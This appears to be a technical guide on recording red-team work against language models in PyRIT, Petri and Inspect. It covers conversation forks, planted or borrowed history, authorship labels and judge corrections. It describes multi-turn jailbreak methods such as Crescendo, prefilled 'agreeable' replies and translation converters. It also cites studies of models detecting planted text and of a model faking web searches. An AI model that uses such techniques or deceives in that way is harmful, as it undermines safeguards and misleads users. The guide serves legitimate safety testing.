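Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, records more. When a program clones a conversation, Mastra stores the identifier of the source conversation, the time, and the last message included. It also returns a map from each old message identifier to the new one. With those fields, F would point to E. The map is useful because a clone can leave messages out, and the last message alone doesn't identify which ones are missing. Since the map is a return value, the program should save it.

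### Branching in CoPyRIT

In PyRIT's graphical interface, an attack can contain several conversations, and Microsoft describes two buttons for branching them. "Branch conversation" copies the messages up to the chosen one into a new conversation in the same attack. "Branch into new attack" copies them into a new attack.

The choice affects how the work appears in the history view, which has one row per attack. If Ben tries ten endings inside one attack, he gets one row with one outcome and a count of conversations. If he makes ten attacks, he gets ten rows, each with its own outcome. If only one ending works, the work could look like a success in the first case and like one success and nine failures in the second. A team should agree on a rule, such as keeping different wordings for the same objective in one attack and starting a new attack whenever the objective changes.

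Sometimes the interface determines how a fork is recorded. Ben can't add to Ana's attack because it is read-only for him, so his first fork has to be a new attack. A second lock would also stop Carla if her active target is M2 and the old attack used M1, because CoPyRIT then blocks sending until she branches. The database similarly raises an error if a program tries to register an existing conversation with a different target.

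In the interface, these locks make every change of operator or target start a new attack. This keeps Ben's messages from ending up under Ana's name, and M2's replies from following M1's in a conversation registered to M1. A script can still put the wrong name on a conversation, because PyRIT also has functions that overwrite the labels and other fields of stored messages.

Two other features can make a record harder to interpret. An operator can promote any conversation in an attack to be its main one. This is convenient when, for example, the seventh branch gave the best result, but a later reader may mistake that branch for the only attempt, so the team should note which conversation was the main one before. Operators can also copy a message's text and attachments into the input box, in either the current conversation or a new one, then edit and send them. The database probably stores the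 sent message as a new one, with no link to the original.

### Rollbacks in Petri

Petri can record branches without starting a new conversation for each one. Its original documentation, Safety Research's *Transcripts*, describes an append-only log with four kinds of event: adding a message, rolling the conversation back, resetting it to a new list of messages, and editing it in place.

Each event applies to one or more views of an audit. The target's view contains what the target received and wrote. There are also views for the auditor, the judge and a combined display. When the auditor rolls the target back, a rollback event is added to the target's view. The auditor's view can stay unchanged, which is consistent with the auditor remembering abandoned branches.

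The documentation gives an example in which the target answers a question about its training cutoff with a date in October 2024. The auditor then rolls back one message, and the target answers that it is unsure. By default, Petri applies the rollback and returns only the second answer. With two settings changed, it returns both answers with a marker at the branch point.

A program can also rebuild the branches as separate conversations:

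1. Start with an empty list and read the events in order.
2. At each new message, add it to the end of the list.
3. At each rollback, remove the messages it covers from the end of the list and save them as an abandoned branch, together with the identifier of the message now at the end.
4. When the events run out, the list is the final conversation.

If the attack that produced A, E and F had run in Petri, it would have produced one transcript. The log would contain the first six turns, a rollback of one turn, a second version of turn 6, another rollback and a third version. The procedure would save two abandoned branches, both starting after turn 5, in the order they happened, an order that can't be determined from PyRIT's original_prompt_id.

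Readers need the markers when they read all the messages together. Without them, the target in the example would appear to give a date and then change its answer. The markers also affect judging, because Petri's judge receives the whole timeline, including abandoned branches. According to Meridian Labs, the judge scores each kind of behaviour from 1 to 10 and cites numbered messages in its written justification. A high score may therefore be based on a reply in a branch that the auditor later discarded. The target still gave that reply, but a reader who opens only the final conversation won't find it, so the record should identify the branch each cited message belongs to.

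A rollback can specify either the number of messages to remove or the identifier of the message to return to. The identifier is safer because views can differ in length. In Safety Research's example, the combined view contains the user's instruction and the target's answer, while the target's view contains only the answer. Rolling back two messages in both views would remove the instruction and the answer from the combined view, but the target's view would have only one message to remove.

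Petri's log records forks within a single audit. The metadata in Safety Research's example includes transcript and model identifiers, dates, tags and the auditor's starting instruction, but has no field for a parent transcript. Someone who copies the first five turns of one audit into another has to record the link themselves, perhaps as a tag.

### What experiment trackers record

A model's training run can take weeks, and an engineer may also want to return to an earlier step and continue with different settings. Experiment trackers, which are programs that log the settings and measurements of each run, have more than one way to connect runs.

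In MLflow, an open-source experiment tracker, a run can have a parent, whose identifier is stored in a tag on the child run. Engineers mostly use this to group runs, such as 20 trials of different settings under one search. A child run doesn't have to start from anything its parent produced. Carla's 20 repetitions would fit this arrangement well as children of one test, but B would not fit as a child of A, because it continues A and isn't part of it. A red team that records both grouping and continuation in one "parent" field will eventually mix them up.

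Weights and Biases, a commercial tracker, has a separate feature for forking. The engineer gives the source run's identifier and a step number, and the new run continues from that step while the source stays unchanged. Neptune, another tracker, recorded the same two facts in fields named fork_run_id and fork_step. For Ben's fork, the equivalent is "A, turn 4". The same two fields would have been enough to show that F came from E.

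Weights and Biases also distinguishes a fork from a rewind, which returns a run to an earlier step under the same identifier. PyRIT's copies resemble forks, and Petri's rollbacks resemble rewinds.

Unlike step numbers in a training run, turn numbers in a conversation can change. If somebody removes an earlier turn, turn 4 becomes turn 3. A fork record should therefore store the identifier of the last copied message, and include the turn number only as a convenience for readers.

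The other difference is what people expect a fork to restore. Engineers know that a tracker copies the log of measurements, and that they must load the saved model from that step themselves. With conversations, it is easier to forget that there may be more to restore than the text. If the target is an email assistant that deletes a message at turn 5, a fork after turn 4 restores the first four turns of text but not the deleted message. Petri mostly avoids this because its auditor invents the results of the target's tools and no real code runs. When the tools are real, the team should note in the fork record which saved copy of the environment it restored, or that it restored none.

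### A link that PyRIT wrote too late

Good fields don't help if the program writes them at the wrong moment. Until May 2026, PyRIT had a fault of this kind in the link between results and the larger run they belonged to, a grouping link like MLflow's.

PyRIT can run a set of attacks together as a scenario. In *FEAT* (2026), the text of pull request 1758, the developer rlundeen2 explains that PyRIT saved each attack's result as soon as it was ready, but wrote the separate list linking results to their scenario only after a whole group of attacks had finished. If the program crashed, ran out of memory or was stopped partway through a group, the finished results stayed in the database with no link to their scenario, and PyRIT ran those attacks again when the scenario resumed.

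Suppose a group has ten objectives and the program crashes after six. The restarted scenario runs all ten, so the database holds 16 results, of which the scenario lists only ten. The duplicated work is a minor loss, but an attack that succeeded before the crash could fail in the repeat, and the scenario's report would then omit a success that is still in the database.

The fix, merged on May 20, 2026, stores the link with each result. PyRIT attaches the scenario's identifier before an attack starts and saves it with the result, in a field that Microsoft's *pyrit scenario* documents as attribution_parent_id. Each result also stores its objective's position in the original list. PyRIT uses the position to determine which objectives remain, because matching by text would treat two identically worded objectives as one. In the example, the restarted scenario would run only objectives 7 to 10,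 and they would keep those numbers.

The pull request sets the link to empty if somebody deletes the scenario. An attack that ran outside any scenario also has an empty link, so the link alone doesn't show whether an attack lost its parent or never had one. The stored position might still distinguish the two cases. A team that cares about the difference should mark scenarios as deleted and keep their rows.

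A fork record can fail in the same way if a tool saves the ancestry of its branches only at the end of a session, because a crash before then will lose it. Abandoned branches are most at risk, since nobody plans to go back to them.

### A procedure for recording a fork

The order of the steps matters, because the link has to exist before anyone can lose it.

1. Choose the source conversation and the last message to copy, and note both identifiers. Also note how many turns the source has at that moment, which shows whether the fork goes back or simply continues from the end.
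2. Create the new conversation's identifier and write the fork record. It should include the person or program that made the fork, the time, and the reason.
3. Copy the messages. Give each copy a new identifier and a pointer to its immediate source, and keep the identifier of the first original as well. Save the copies and the fork record in one database transaction, which saves either everything or nothing.
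4. Restore the environment if the target has real tools, and record which saved copy was used. If the tool caches replies, note whether the branches share a cache.
5. Send the first new message only after the save has succeeded.
6. When leaving a branch, record its last message, the reason for leaving and the conversation that replaced it, if there is one. Do this for branches with no new messages too, and don't delete them.
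7. When a tool rolls back inside one conversation, write an event with the identifier of the message it returned to, and keep the messages it removed.
8. After a crash, look for conversations that contain copied messages but have no fork record. Label any link reconstructed from timestamps or matching text as inferred.

In PyRIT, the pointer to the immediate source can go in a message's prompt_metadata, a field for a team's own data. PyRIT copies this metadata along with the message, so if F is a copy of E, F's messages will have E's pointers to A, and the program has to replace them with pointers to E. The fork record can go in a separate table or in the description that PyRIT stores with each related conversation.

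For the third attempt by Ana's attacker, the two entries would look like this:

```
FORK
new conversation:     F
source conversation:  E
last message copied:  E5-reply
turns in source:      6
made by:              Ana's automated attacker
time:                 Monday, 10:31
reason:               M1 refused at turn 6 of E
environment:          none, text only

BRANCH LEFT
conversation:         E
last message:         E6-reply
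reason:               refusal
continued in:         F
```

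## Recording an old transcript reused as history

When Ben forked A, he kept using M1, so M1 had written every reply in his copy. Carla loaded the same turns for M2, so M2 received five replies that were labelled as its own but written by M1.

Researchers call text that a model produced itself on-policy, and other text off-policy. The difference matters for gradual attacks such as Crescendo, which Microsoft's *pyrit executor attack* says work partly because models rely on text they generated. A fork on the same target preserves text which that target generated, whereas reused history makes the target continue from a point in the conversation it might never have reached.

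The setup around the model may have changed too. Suppose M1's system prompt, its standing instructions from the developer, told it to act as a shopping assistant, and M2 has no system prompt. M1's remarks about discounts will look odd coming from M2. If the old transcript includes calls to a search tool that M2 lacks, the history shows M2 doing something it cannot do. Even a model with the same name may be a newer version. The record should therefore describe both setups, including the exact model version, system prompt and tool definitions, because most of this can't be worked out from the messages.

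### Labels for a message's origin

Chat software normally stores a role with each message, which shows whether it stands on the user's side of the conversation or the model's. A role is a position and doesn't identify the writer. A separate origin field can do that, with five possible labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Generated by this target | The target wrote it, in its current version and setup |
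| Copied from another target | A different model, version or setup gave it as a real reply |
| Simulated by a model | A model working for the red team wrote it, playing either the attacker or the target |
| Edited | A person or program changed the text after its author had finished |
| Written by hand | A person typed it |

"Edited" is added to another label and never replaces it, because a reader needs to know what kind of text was edited. The second label, "copied from another target", is deliberately strict and applies even to a reply M2 gave last month under a different system prompt, since M2 might not give that reply today.

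Conversation C has twelve messages, which get these labels:

| Messages in C | Role | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 1 to 4, messages | User | Simulated by a model (Ana's automated attacker) |
| Turns 1 to 4, replies | Model | Copied from another target (M1) |
| Turn 5, message | User | Written by hand (Ben) |
| Turn 5, reply | Model | Copied from another target (M1) |
| Turn 6, message | User | Written by hand (Carla), then edited (translation converter) |
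| Turn 6, reply | Model | Generated by this target (M2) |

The labels on the replies matter most for interpreting the result. A real attacker can send M2 any message, so it makes little difference whether Ben or a program wrote the one at turn 5. But far fewer people can insert replies into the conversation as if M2 had written them.

### How PyRIT loads old history

PyRIT's term for reused history is "prepended conversation". In the mid-2026 releases, the operator supplies a list of messages, and PyRIT copies them into its memory under the new conversation's identifier, leaving the originals unchanged. It also changes the role of each copied reply from `assistant` to `simulated_assistant`, which Microsoft says is for traceability. In a printed transcript, these replies appear under the heading "ASSISTANT (SIMULATED)".

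The marking separates inherited replies from new ones, which is the most important distinction, but it doesn't show where an inherited reply came from. M1's real replies in C would get the same role as replies that a model invented or a person typed. So would M2's own earlier replies if Carla resumed an old conversation with M2 this way. Microsoft's *Attack Configuration* lists resuming a prior conversation and planting an agreeable reply as two uses of the same feature. A team that wants to record the origin of each reply has to store it separately, for example in the message's metadata.

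PyRIT counts each inherited reply as a turn toward the attack's limit. Its Crescendo attack allows ten turns by default, so C's five inherited turns would leave five for M2. If the history alone exceeds the limit, PyRIT raises an error. The inherited turns also appear in the reported total. In the sample run in Microsoft's *Simulated Conversations*, the attack inherits three turns and the result reads "Objective achieved in 5 turns", although only two of them involved the target. A comparison of how quickly attacks succeed against different models should count only the new turns. For C, the record should show five inherited turns and one new one.

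If the history ends with an unanswered message, PyRIT sends that message to the target next. Carla could therefore load B without M1's last reply, and PyRIT would send Ben's message at turn 5 to M2 for a new answer.

PyRIT converters can alter inherited messages as well as new ones, and a setting determines which roles they apply to. An older interface, documented in Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.ConversationManager*, accepted one list of converters for inherited user messages and another for inherited replies. Carla's translation converter may therefore have changed more than turn 6. If it also ran on the older user messages, M2 received Ana's and Ben's messages in translation, between M1's replies in English. That would be a different test from translating only turn 6, but the history view would show the same converter in either case.

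She can check by comparing each inherited message's original and converted text. The converter's name may also help. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.prompt_normalizer.prompt_normalizer*, from an older release, shows PyRIT adding each converter's identifier to the messages it processes.

### When the target receives something else

The history in PyRIT's memory can differ from what the target receives. Some targets accept only a single message, with no earlier conversation. PyRIT can convert the history to plain text and send it as one user message, and Microsoft planned to make this automatic for such targets from version 0.16. The target then receives the old replies as part of a user message, so the attack no longer depends on the target treating them as its own.

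Flattening can also lose material. Microsoft's example starts with a system prompt, a user's greeting and a friendly reply, and its objective is a chemistry question. The printed message includes the greeting and the reply but omits the system prompt and the question.

PyRIT's attack on live voice models, BargeInAttack, has a larger gap between what it records and what it sends to the model. It saves the whole prepended conversation to memory but passes only the opening system message to the voice session. A reader of the stored transcript will see several turns of history that the model never received.

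Inspect had a related problem. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), a fix released on October 25, 2026 stopped logged model inputs from changing when an agent later edited a message in place. In logs from before the fix, the recorded input to a call may include edits made after the call. This is another reason to save a copy of each request when the program sends it.

### One target per conversation

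PyRIT ties each conversation to exactly one target. A program registers the target when it creates the conversation, and the functions that add messages don't take a target. Microsoft says this keeps ownership of a conversation in one place. Registering the same target again has no effect, so an attack can safely do it on every turn. Registering a different one raises an error, which is why Carla had to copy B's turns into a new conversation.

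The rule guarantees only that every new message in C went to M2, not that M2 wrote the earlier replies. It may also miss a change of target if a provider updates M2 but keeps the same name and address, since the stored target may look the same. A team should start a new conversation after any known change of version or system prompt, and label the earlier replies as copied.

### Simulated conversations

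An operator with no suitable transcript can have PyRIT generate one. One model, which the red team controls, plays both the attacker and the target for a set number of turns, three by default. PyRIT can also have the model write a final user message designed to get the real target to comply. The operator then loads the result as a prepended conversation. In C's terms, every inherited message would be "simulated by a model".

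This takes few resources, and the team can reuse the result on many targets. But nobody has tested such a history on a real target, and it may be poor. In Microsoft's sample run, the model playing the attacker opened with a refusal, as if it were the assistant. The next two turns were mostly polite offers of help. The attack still succeeded in the two new turns that followed. The target might well have given the same answers without the history, so the success is not evidence that the simulated turns had any effect.

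PyRIT can store the configuration for a simulated conversation. According to Microsoft's *pyrit.models.SeedSimulatedConversation*, this includes the locations of the prompt files, the number of turns and the PyRIT version. A SHA-256 hash identifies the configuration, but two runs with the same configuration and hash can produce different conversations. The configuration omits the model that plays the two roles, which the operator supplies at run time. It also refers to prompt files by location, so someone could rewrite a file without changing the configuration.

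The documentation is inconsistent about the simulated target's default system prompt. According to the recipe's description, the target gets a prompt telling it to comply unless the operator chooses another, but according to the loading function's description, it gets no system prompt. A team should save the generated messages, the name and version of the model that wrote them, and the full text of the prompts it received. The recipe's hash is useful for grouping runs but can't replace any of these records.

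### Do models behave differently after replies they didn't write?

Models sometimes notice prefilled text, though how often depends heavily on the model and the material. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which has several co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides the most direct evidence.

The researchers began with 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. Each model answered seven rewordings of every question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which that model's preference was stable. They then planted text in the model's reasoning, at the start of its current reply, or as a complete earlier reply, which is the closest of the three to reused history. After the planted reply, they sent a fixed follow-up message asking for one final answer.

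The study separately measured whether the model, when asked, correctly identified text as not its own (detection) and whether its final answer moved away from the planted position (resistance). When the inserted text argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of insertions, depending on their location, and never flagged an untouched conversation. With planted earlier replies, it resisted without detecting the insertion in 28% of trials, and detected the insertion but did not resist in only 4%.

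A model may resist planted text without noticing that someone else wrote it. All eight models in the main experiment resisted much more often when the planted text opposed their preference than when it supported it. The simplest explanation is that a model tends to return to its usual answer, whoever wrote the previous one. The effect on Carla's test is the same either way. If M2 would never have given M1's partial answer at turn 5, it may pull back at turn 6, where it might have continued from a milder answer of its own.

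Wang and colleagues also tried material closer to a red team's. In one test, the earlier turns showed an AI agent misbehaving, and Claude Opus 4.5 said the turns were not its own in 88% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no examples of the model's own misbehaviour for comparison, so a model that disowned all bad behaviour, including its own, would score just as well.

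In a further 17,835 transcripts of ordinary coding, agent work and chat, Claude Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own coding work but close to chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to claim work that had succeeded, and others used clues left by the software. One way of reloading saved messages in Inspect added hidden tags to replies from GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for its answer. Removing them changed the results substantially. A red team that moves transcripts between tools could leave similar traces, so it should compare the raw request with one from a normal conversation before attributing a result to the target.

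In a more controlled experiment, 14 models read the same conversations, either intact or with one reply replaced. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.80 at detecting the replacement, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when simply asked to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. So if M2 doesn't object to its borrowed history, that is only weak evidence that it took the replies for its own.

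These models are several releases old, and newer ones may be better at spotting text they didn't write. A team can check its own target by asking, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the model wrote the earlier replies. The team should also ask this in some conversations where the model did write them, to check that the model doesn't always answer "no".

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tests OpenAI's method of forecasting a new model's behaviour from old conversations and separates two sources of error. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, and then in conversations from its own. The difference shows how much reusing the older model's conversations distorts the forecast. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies in the test setup with its replies in the real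 product, which shows the effect of the surrounding software.

The software mattered more. The forecast's largest error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and found 35.2, a factor of 21. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

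The team also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those made from recent data. Some of the difference is probably due to the older models' replies, but people also use chatbots differently now.

Red-team openings are less ordinary than these conversations. Also, an average over many thousands of chats can be accurate even when the result for one conversation is badly wrong.

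### Restoring files, accounts and tools

The large effect of the environment matters to anyone who tests agents, because loading old messages restores only the text. For example, a coding agent might install a package at turn 2, save a password to a file at turn 3 and log in to a test account at turn 4. If an operator loads all four turns into a new environment, the history describes a package, a file and a login that don't exist there.

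The new target's next command will probably fail because of the missing state. The target may then give up, which could look like a refusal, or improvise a repair, which could look like misbehaviour.

Inspect can save and restore part of this state. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes a feature for long tests that might crash. At intervals, Inspect saves a checkpoint from which it can resume the test. It covers some kinds of state and not others:

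| State | In an Inspect checkpoint? | What the team may still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and the agent's own variables | Yes, if the agent supports checkpoints | Register important variables in a custom agent |
| Files in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works | The home directory by default, or a chosen list of directories | List any others, and keep nothing important in a `.cache` directory, which Inspect always skips |
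| Inspect's shared data and event log for the test | Yes | Nothing |
| Running programs and open connections | No | Restart them |
| Sent emails, remote databases and online accounts | No | Reset them or use fresh test accounts |

To resume a run, Inspect creates a new sandbox, runs its setup script and copies the saved files into it. It puts the earlier events under a separate heading in the new log, `prior_run`, so readers can tell them from the new ones.

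Inspect's default checkpoint settings suit crash recovery better than reuse. Inspect saves a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A six-turn conversation may never reach that. It also deletes the checkpoints once the test finishes successfully. A red team that might want to return to turn 4 should save a checkpoint after every turn and set Inspect to keep them. Automatic recovery continues the same test from its latest checkpoint, so a team that wants to start a different model from an earlier checkpoint would have to set that up and check it itself.

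Until a fix on October 21, 2026, an interrupted set of tests could resume in the sandbox named in the previous log instead of the one the current task specified. A transcript wouldn't necessarily show which sandbox the tests had used.

Fuller snapshots also have gaps. gVisor, a program that isolates software from the computer it runs on, can save running processes, but its *checkpoint restore* explains that open network connections break and the application has to reconnect. Restoring a sandbox snapshot also cannot recall an email that has already reached someone else's server.

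When restoring the real state is impossible or unsafe, a model can simulate the tools' results. OpenAI tried this with about 120,000 internal coding sessions. A second model imitated the tools using the original transcript, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to distinguish the real continuation from the simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the real one in 11.6% of cases without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

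Williams and colleagues note that the original transcript helps less when the new model takes a very different path. Such divergence is likely in red teaming, where the interesting moment is often when the target does something new. Invented tool results should also be labeled "simulated by a model". If an agent appears to delete a customer's files but a model made up the confirmation, the agent did issue the command, but nobody has shown that it would have worked.

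### Interpreting a result after borrowed history

Carla's repetitions show that, with the recorded setup, M2 complied with her translated message after these five turns in 14 of 20 tries. This is a weakness wherever outsiders can supply the history, as developers who use a model through an API often can. Ordinary users of a chat app usually can't supply it, so the finding matters for them only if they can bring M2 to a similar point through its own replies.

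Some products don't accept every kind of reused history. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains that, by default, Petri no longer lets its auditor write text for the target, because many leading models no longer let developers write the start of a reply. Before reporting a weakness, a team should check that the product accepts the kind of history it used.

The 14 successes don't establish that a six-turn attack on M2 would work from the beginning, or that the history helped at all.

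Refusals should be interpreted with the same caution. If M2 had refused all 20 times, it might have been because M1's partial answer was unlike anything M2 would say. An attack that built gradually on M2's own, milder replies could still succeed. If a team tests a model only on borrowed transcripts and concludes that it resists gradual attacks, the result may instead reflect how the model reacts to another model's words.

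To find out how M2 handles a user who starts a new conversation, Carla needs a conversation in which M2 generates every reply. She would have to run Ana's automated attacker against M2 from the first turn and let it adapt to M2's replies. Resending the old messages in order wouldn't work, because the attacker wrote them in response to M1, and they may make no sense after M2's answers.

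## Recording manual work and later corrections

Ana's automated attacker wrote four of the five messages in conversation B, so B is 80% automated by message count. But Ben wrote the message that got a partial answer from M1. Labeling B "manual" or "automated" would therefore hide either the attacker's work or Ben's. "Mixed" is accurate, but it also describes many conversations that have little else in common.

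### Authorship by message and by edit

The author field in each message's record avoids the problem, but a single name isn't always enough. A message may go through several steps before the target receives it, and each step needs its own entry:

| Who or what acted | What to store |
|---|---|
| A person typing | The person's name and the text |
| An attacker model | Its exact version, its instructions and the person who started it |
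| A template, meaning a prompt with gaps to fill in | Its identifier and version, the words that filled the gaps, and who chose them |
| A converter | Its name and settings, and the text before and after |
| A person editing a model's draft | The draft, the final text and the editor's name |

Ben's message in B needs only one step:

```
MESSAGE:     B5-message
step 1:      written by Ben
had read:    A, turns 1 to 6
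reason:      the attacker asked for too much at turn 5
sent as:     written, no converter
```

Suppose Ben had instead asked the attacker for a draft, deleted its last sentence and sent the rest. The record would then have two steps, a draft by the attacker and an edit by Ben. The deleted sentence might have made M1 refuse, so the record should keep both texts, rather than just a summary such as "90% written by a model", to let readers judge the effect of the edit. If the attacker offers five drafts and Ben sends the third unchanged, the record should also keep the other four to show what he chose from, even though the model wrote every word he sent.

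People can also steer an attacker without writing anything the target receives. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* describes how a person can connect to an agent running in Inspect, interrupt it and send it instructions. Inspect logs each instruction as a message with the source "operator" and each interruption as an event. If Ben tells an automated attacker what to try next, the target's side of the conversation might contain nothing he typed, so the record should link his instruction to the messages that followed it.

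The value "operator" shows that a person stepped in, but not which person. The server that accepts the instructions has no login system of its own, so anyone who can reach its network port can direct the agent. A team with several operators has to record their names separately.

Older PyRIT logs may record a person's edits as a converter's work. The HumanInTheLoopConverter let someone review and change a message before it was sent. Microsoft's *PyRIT GUI (CoPyRIT)* lists this converter as deprecated, with removal planned for version 0.13.0. A program that counts every converter as automation will misclassify those edits.

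Some authorship is invisible to any of these tools. If Ben gets a draft from a chatbot in another window and pastes it into CoPyRIT, the software can record only that Ben sent it, so he has to add a note himself that the draft came from a chatbot.

### PyRIT's operator and operation labels

PyRIT stores the person and the exercise as labels named "operator" and "operation". A team can set labels in an environment variable, GLOBAL_MEMORY_LABELS, which applies them to everything that any attack sends, and can pass further labels to a single attack in a script. According to Microsoft, PyRIT merges the two sets and uses the passed-in value if both define the same label.

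That is usually sensible, because the script is more specific. It goes wrong when people share scripts. Suppose Carla has set the variable to her own name and runs a script that Ana gave her:

| Label | Carla's environment | Ana's script | What PyRIT stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| operator | carla | ana | ana |
| operation | second operation | not set | second operation |
| technique | not set | translation | translation |

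Carla's work is now recorded under Ana's name, in an operation Ana may have had no part in. Copying from documentation carries the same risk. An example script from Microsoft names "roakey" as the operator and "op_trash_panda" as the operation, and anyone who forgets to change those lines will record their work under roakey's name. It is safer to set the operator only in the environment, and to have shared scripts stop with an error if they find two different names.

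Forks can spread a wrong label. If the copies in B keep Ana's label, that is correct for turns 1 to 4. But if Ben's software then applies the same label to the whole conversation, his message is attributed to her. Replacing every label in B with Ben's name attributes her messages to him. Both errors come from using one label for the person running the conversation and the author of each message. A team should use "operator" only for the person running the conversation and record authorship on each message.

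Resending old messages by label can multiply them. In Microsoft's example, a script sends two prompts with a group label, searches for that label, and resends the results with a new converter. The resent prompts get the same group label, so a second search and resend in the same session would find four prompts, and a third would find eight. Giving each resend a new label, with a link to the old group, prevents this.

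People can also edit labels directly in CoPyRIT, according to Microsoft, which mentions no history of earlier values in its description of the feature. If somebody changes B's operator from Ben to Carla on Friday, a reader on Monday may see only Carla's name, with no sign that it replaced Ben's. A team can keep its own list of changes, with the old value, new value, editor, time and reason for each.

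### Edits with a history in Inspect

Inspect keeps a list like this. When someone changes a log's tags or metadata through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original values and records the change in an append-only history. UK AISI's *Log Files* gives the example of a reviewer who replaces the tag "needs_qa" with "qa_passed". Every entry includes a time and an author. Giving a reason is optional, so a team that wants reasons recorded has to require them.

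Similarly, when someone edits a score, Inspect keeps all the earlier values and adds an event to the log of the sample, its term for one test case. If the edit supplies new metadata, it completely replaces the old metadata, which can remove the judge's explanation from the current view. The explanation remains in the score's history.

A person can invalidate a sample that should never have counted, perhaps because the target's provider had a fault, and record why. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* explains that Inspect will then automatically retry the log when someone next runs its evaluation set. The function that reverses an invalidation doesn't accept an author or a reason, so someone who restores a sample should add a metadata entry explaining the decision. Otherwise, later readers may not learn that anyone doubted the result.

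People also intervene while a test is running. The commands in UK AISI's *Control Channel* let them change limits, cancel a stalled sample or rerun a failed one from another terminal. When someone changes a setting, the log records the new value, the previous one where available, who changed it and when, and whether the change affected one task or every task in the same process.

These changes can affect results. Suppose Carla's automated attack allows 10 messages per sample, and she raises the limit to 20 halfway through. The later attacks have more chances to succeed, so a single success rate for all the samples would mix results from two different tests. Inspect also stores the message limit that applied to each sample, so a reader can separate the two groups.

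The edit history of an Inspect log can be incomplete, because a program can load the file, change a score directly and save it without adding an entry. Running a new judge over an old log can also erase evidence. Inspect puts the new scores beside the old ones by default, but UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes an overwrite mode that removes the old ones. The history itself also had a smaller fault until a fix released on October 28, 2026. UK AISI notes that an edit that cleared a field could read back as if it had left the field unchanged. A team can protect itself by keeping the original file read-only and making corrections in a copy.

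### Correcting one verdict

Suppose Carla ran her 20 repetitions in Inspect as 20 epochs, meaning repeats of the same sample. A judge model marked 14 as successes. Ben reads the replies and finds that in epoch 7, M2 translated Carla's message back into English instead of answering it.

This is a plausible mistake. Li, Han and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 study from the data company Scale AI. They found that it often accepted answers to only part of a harmful request and replies that merely repeated text the target model had been given.

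Ben makes the correction as follows:

1. He opens a copy of the log and notes the current rate, 70%.
2. He changes the verdict for epoch 7 from success to failure. He has to give the epoch number, because the sample has 20 of them.
3. He enters his name and the reason, "M2 translated the message without answering it".
4. Inspect keeps the old verdict in the score's history and recalculates the rate as 13 of 20, or 65%.
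5. He saves the log. Until he does, the correction exists only in the computer's memory.
6. He tells anyone who has already cited 70%.

A different kind of correction would have produced a different number:

| Correction | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Change the verdict to failure | 13 of 20, or 65% |
| Exclude epoch 7 | 13 of 19, or about 68% |
| Invalidate epoch 7 and run it again | 13 or 14 of 20, depending on the new reply |

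Changing the verdict on epoch 7 is the right choice. M2 received the message and replied, so excluding the run would discard a real failure of the attack. Running it again would give the attack a second chance that the other failures didn't get. Exclusion, which UK AISI's *inspect log* documents as a single command, suits a run where the message never reached M2.

If Ben reads only the 14 successes, his corrections can lower the success rate but not raise it. He should also read the six failures, or a random sample of them in a larger test. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify replies to automated attacks, then checked 100 randomly chosen replies it had labeled harmless and found no mistakes. This gave them some reason to have people review only the replies it had flagged.

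The same judge erred differently on conversations led by people, rejecting 6% to 12% of the attacks that human reviewers had approved, depending on the target. Li and colleagues excluded these attacks from their results, which made their estimate of human success deliberately conservative. A team that compares manual with automated attacks should check its judge on both.

Correcting a single verdict isn't enough when the mistake has a general cause. If the judge counts translations as answers, it has probably misjudged other replies too. Carla could then clarify the judge's instructions and score all the old replies again, keeping both sets of verdicts.

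### Comparing people with automation

Studies that compare human and automated attackers have to decide how to classify work that mixes the two. Li and colleagues had no mixed group. They compared red teamers, who each had up to 30 minutes in a chat interface, with six existing attack programs. The targets were versions of a small Llama 3 model with different defences. On the three defences where they ran both, people succeeded on 52%, 75% and 88% of the harmful requests, while at least one of the six programs succeeded on 8%, 10% and 68%.

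The programs had only one turn, though, while people could hold a conversation. People also cost far more, and Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. The study is good evidence that defences tested on single messages can fail in conversation. It is much weaker evidence about how people and programs compare as attackers, and automated multi-turn attackers like Ana's have since become common.

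Scale AI published the successful attacks as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. Each conversation has one of seven tactic labels, such as "Obfuscation" or "Request Framing". Attacks could combine several tactics, but the red teamer chose the dominant one as the label. Conversations average more than five prompts, so a single label leaves out much of what happened. Conversation C, for example, would have to be labeled either gradual escalation or translation. The labels are useful for finding examples, but they can't show how often people used a tactic, or at which turn.

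Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) did include mixed work in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They studied Crucible, a platform run by the security company Dreadnode where people try to extract secrets from models or otherwise defeat their protections. Users could type into a web page or send requests from a program. The data covers 1,674 users, 30 challenges and 214,271 attempts between February 2024 and March 2025.

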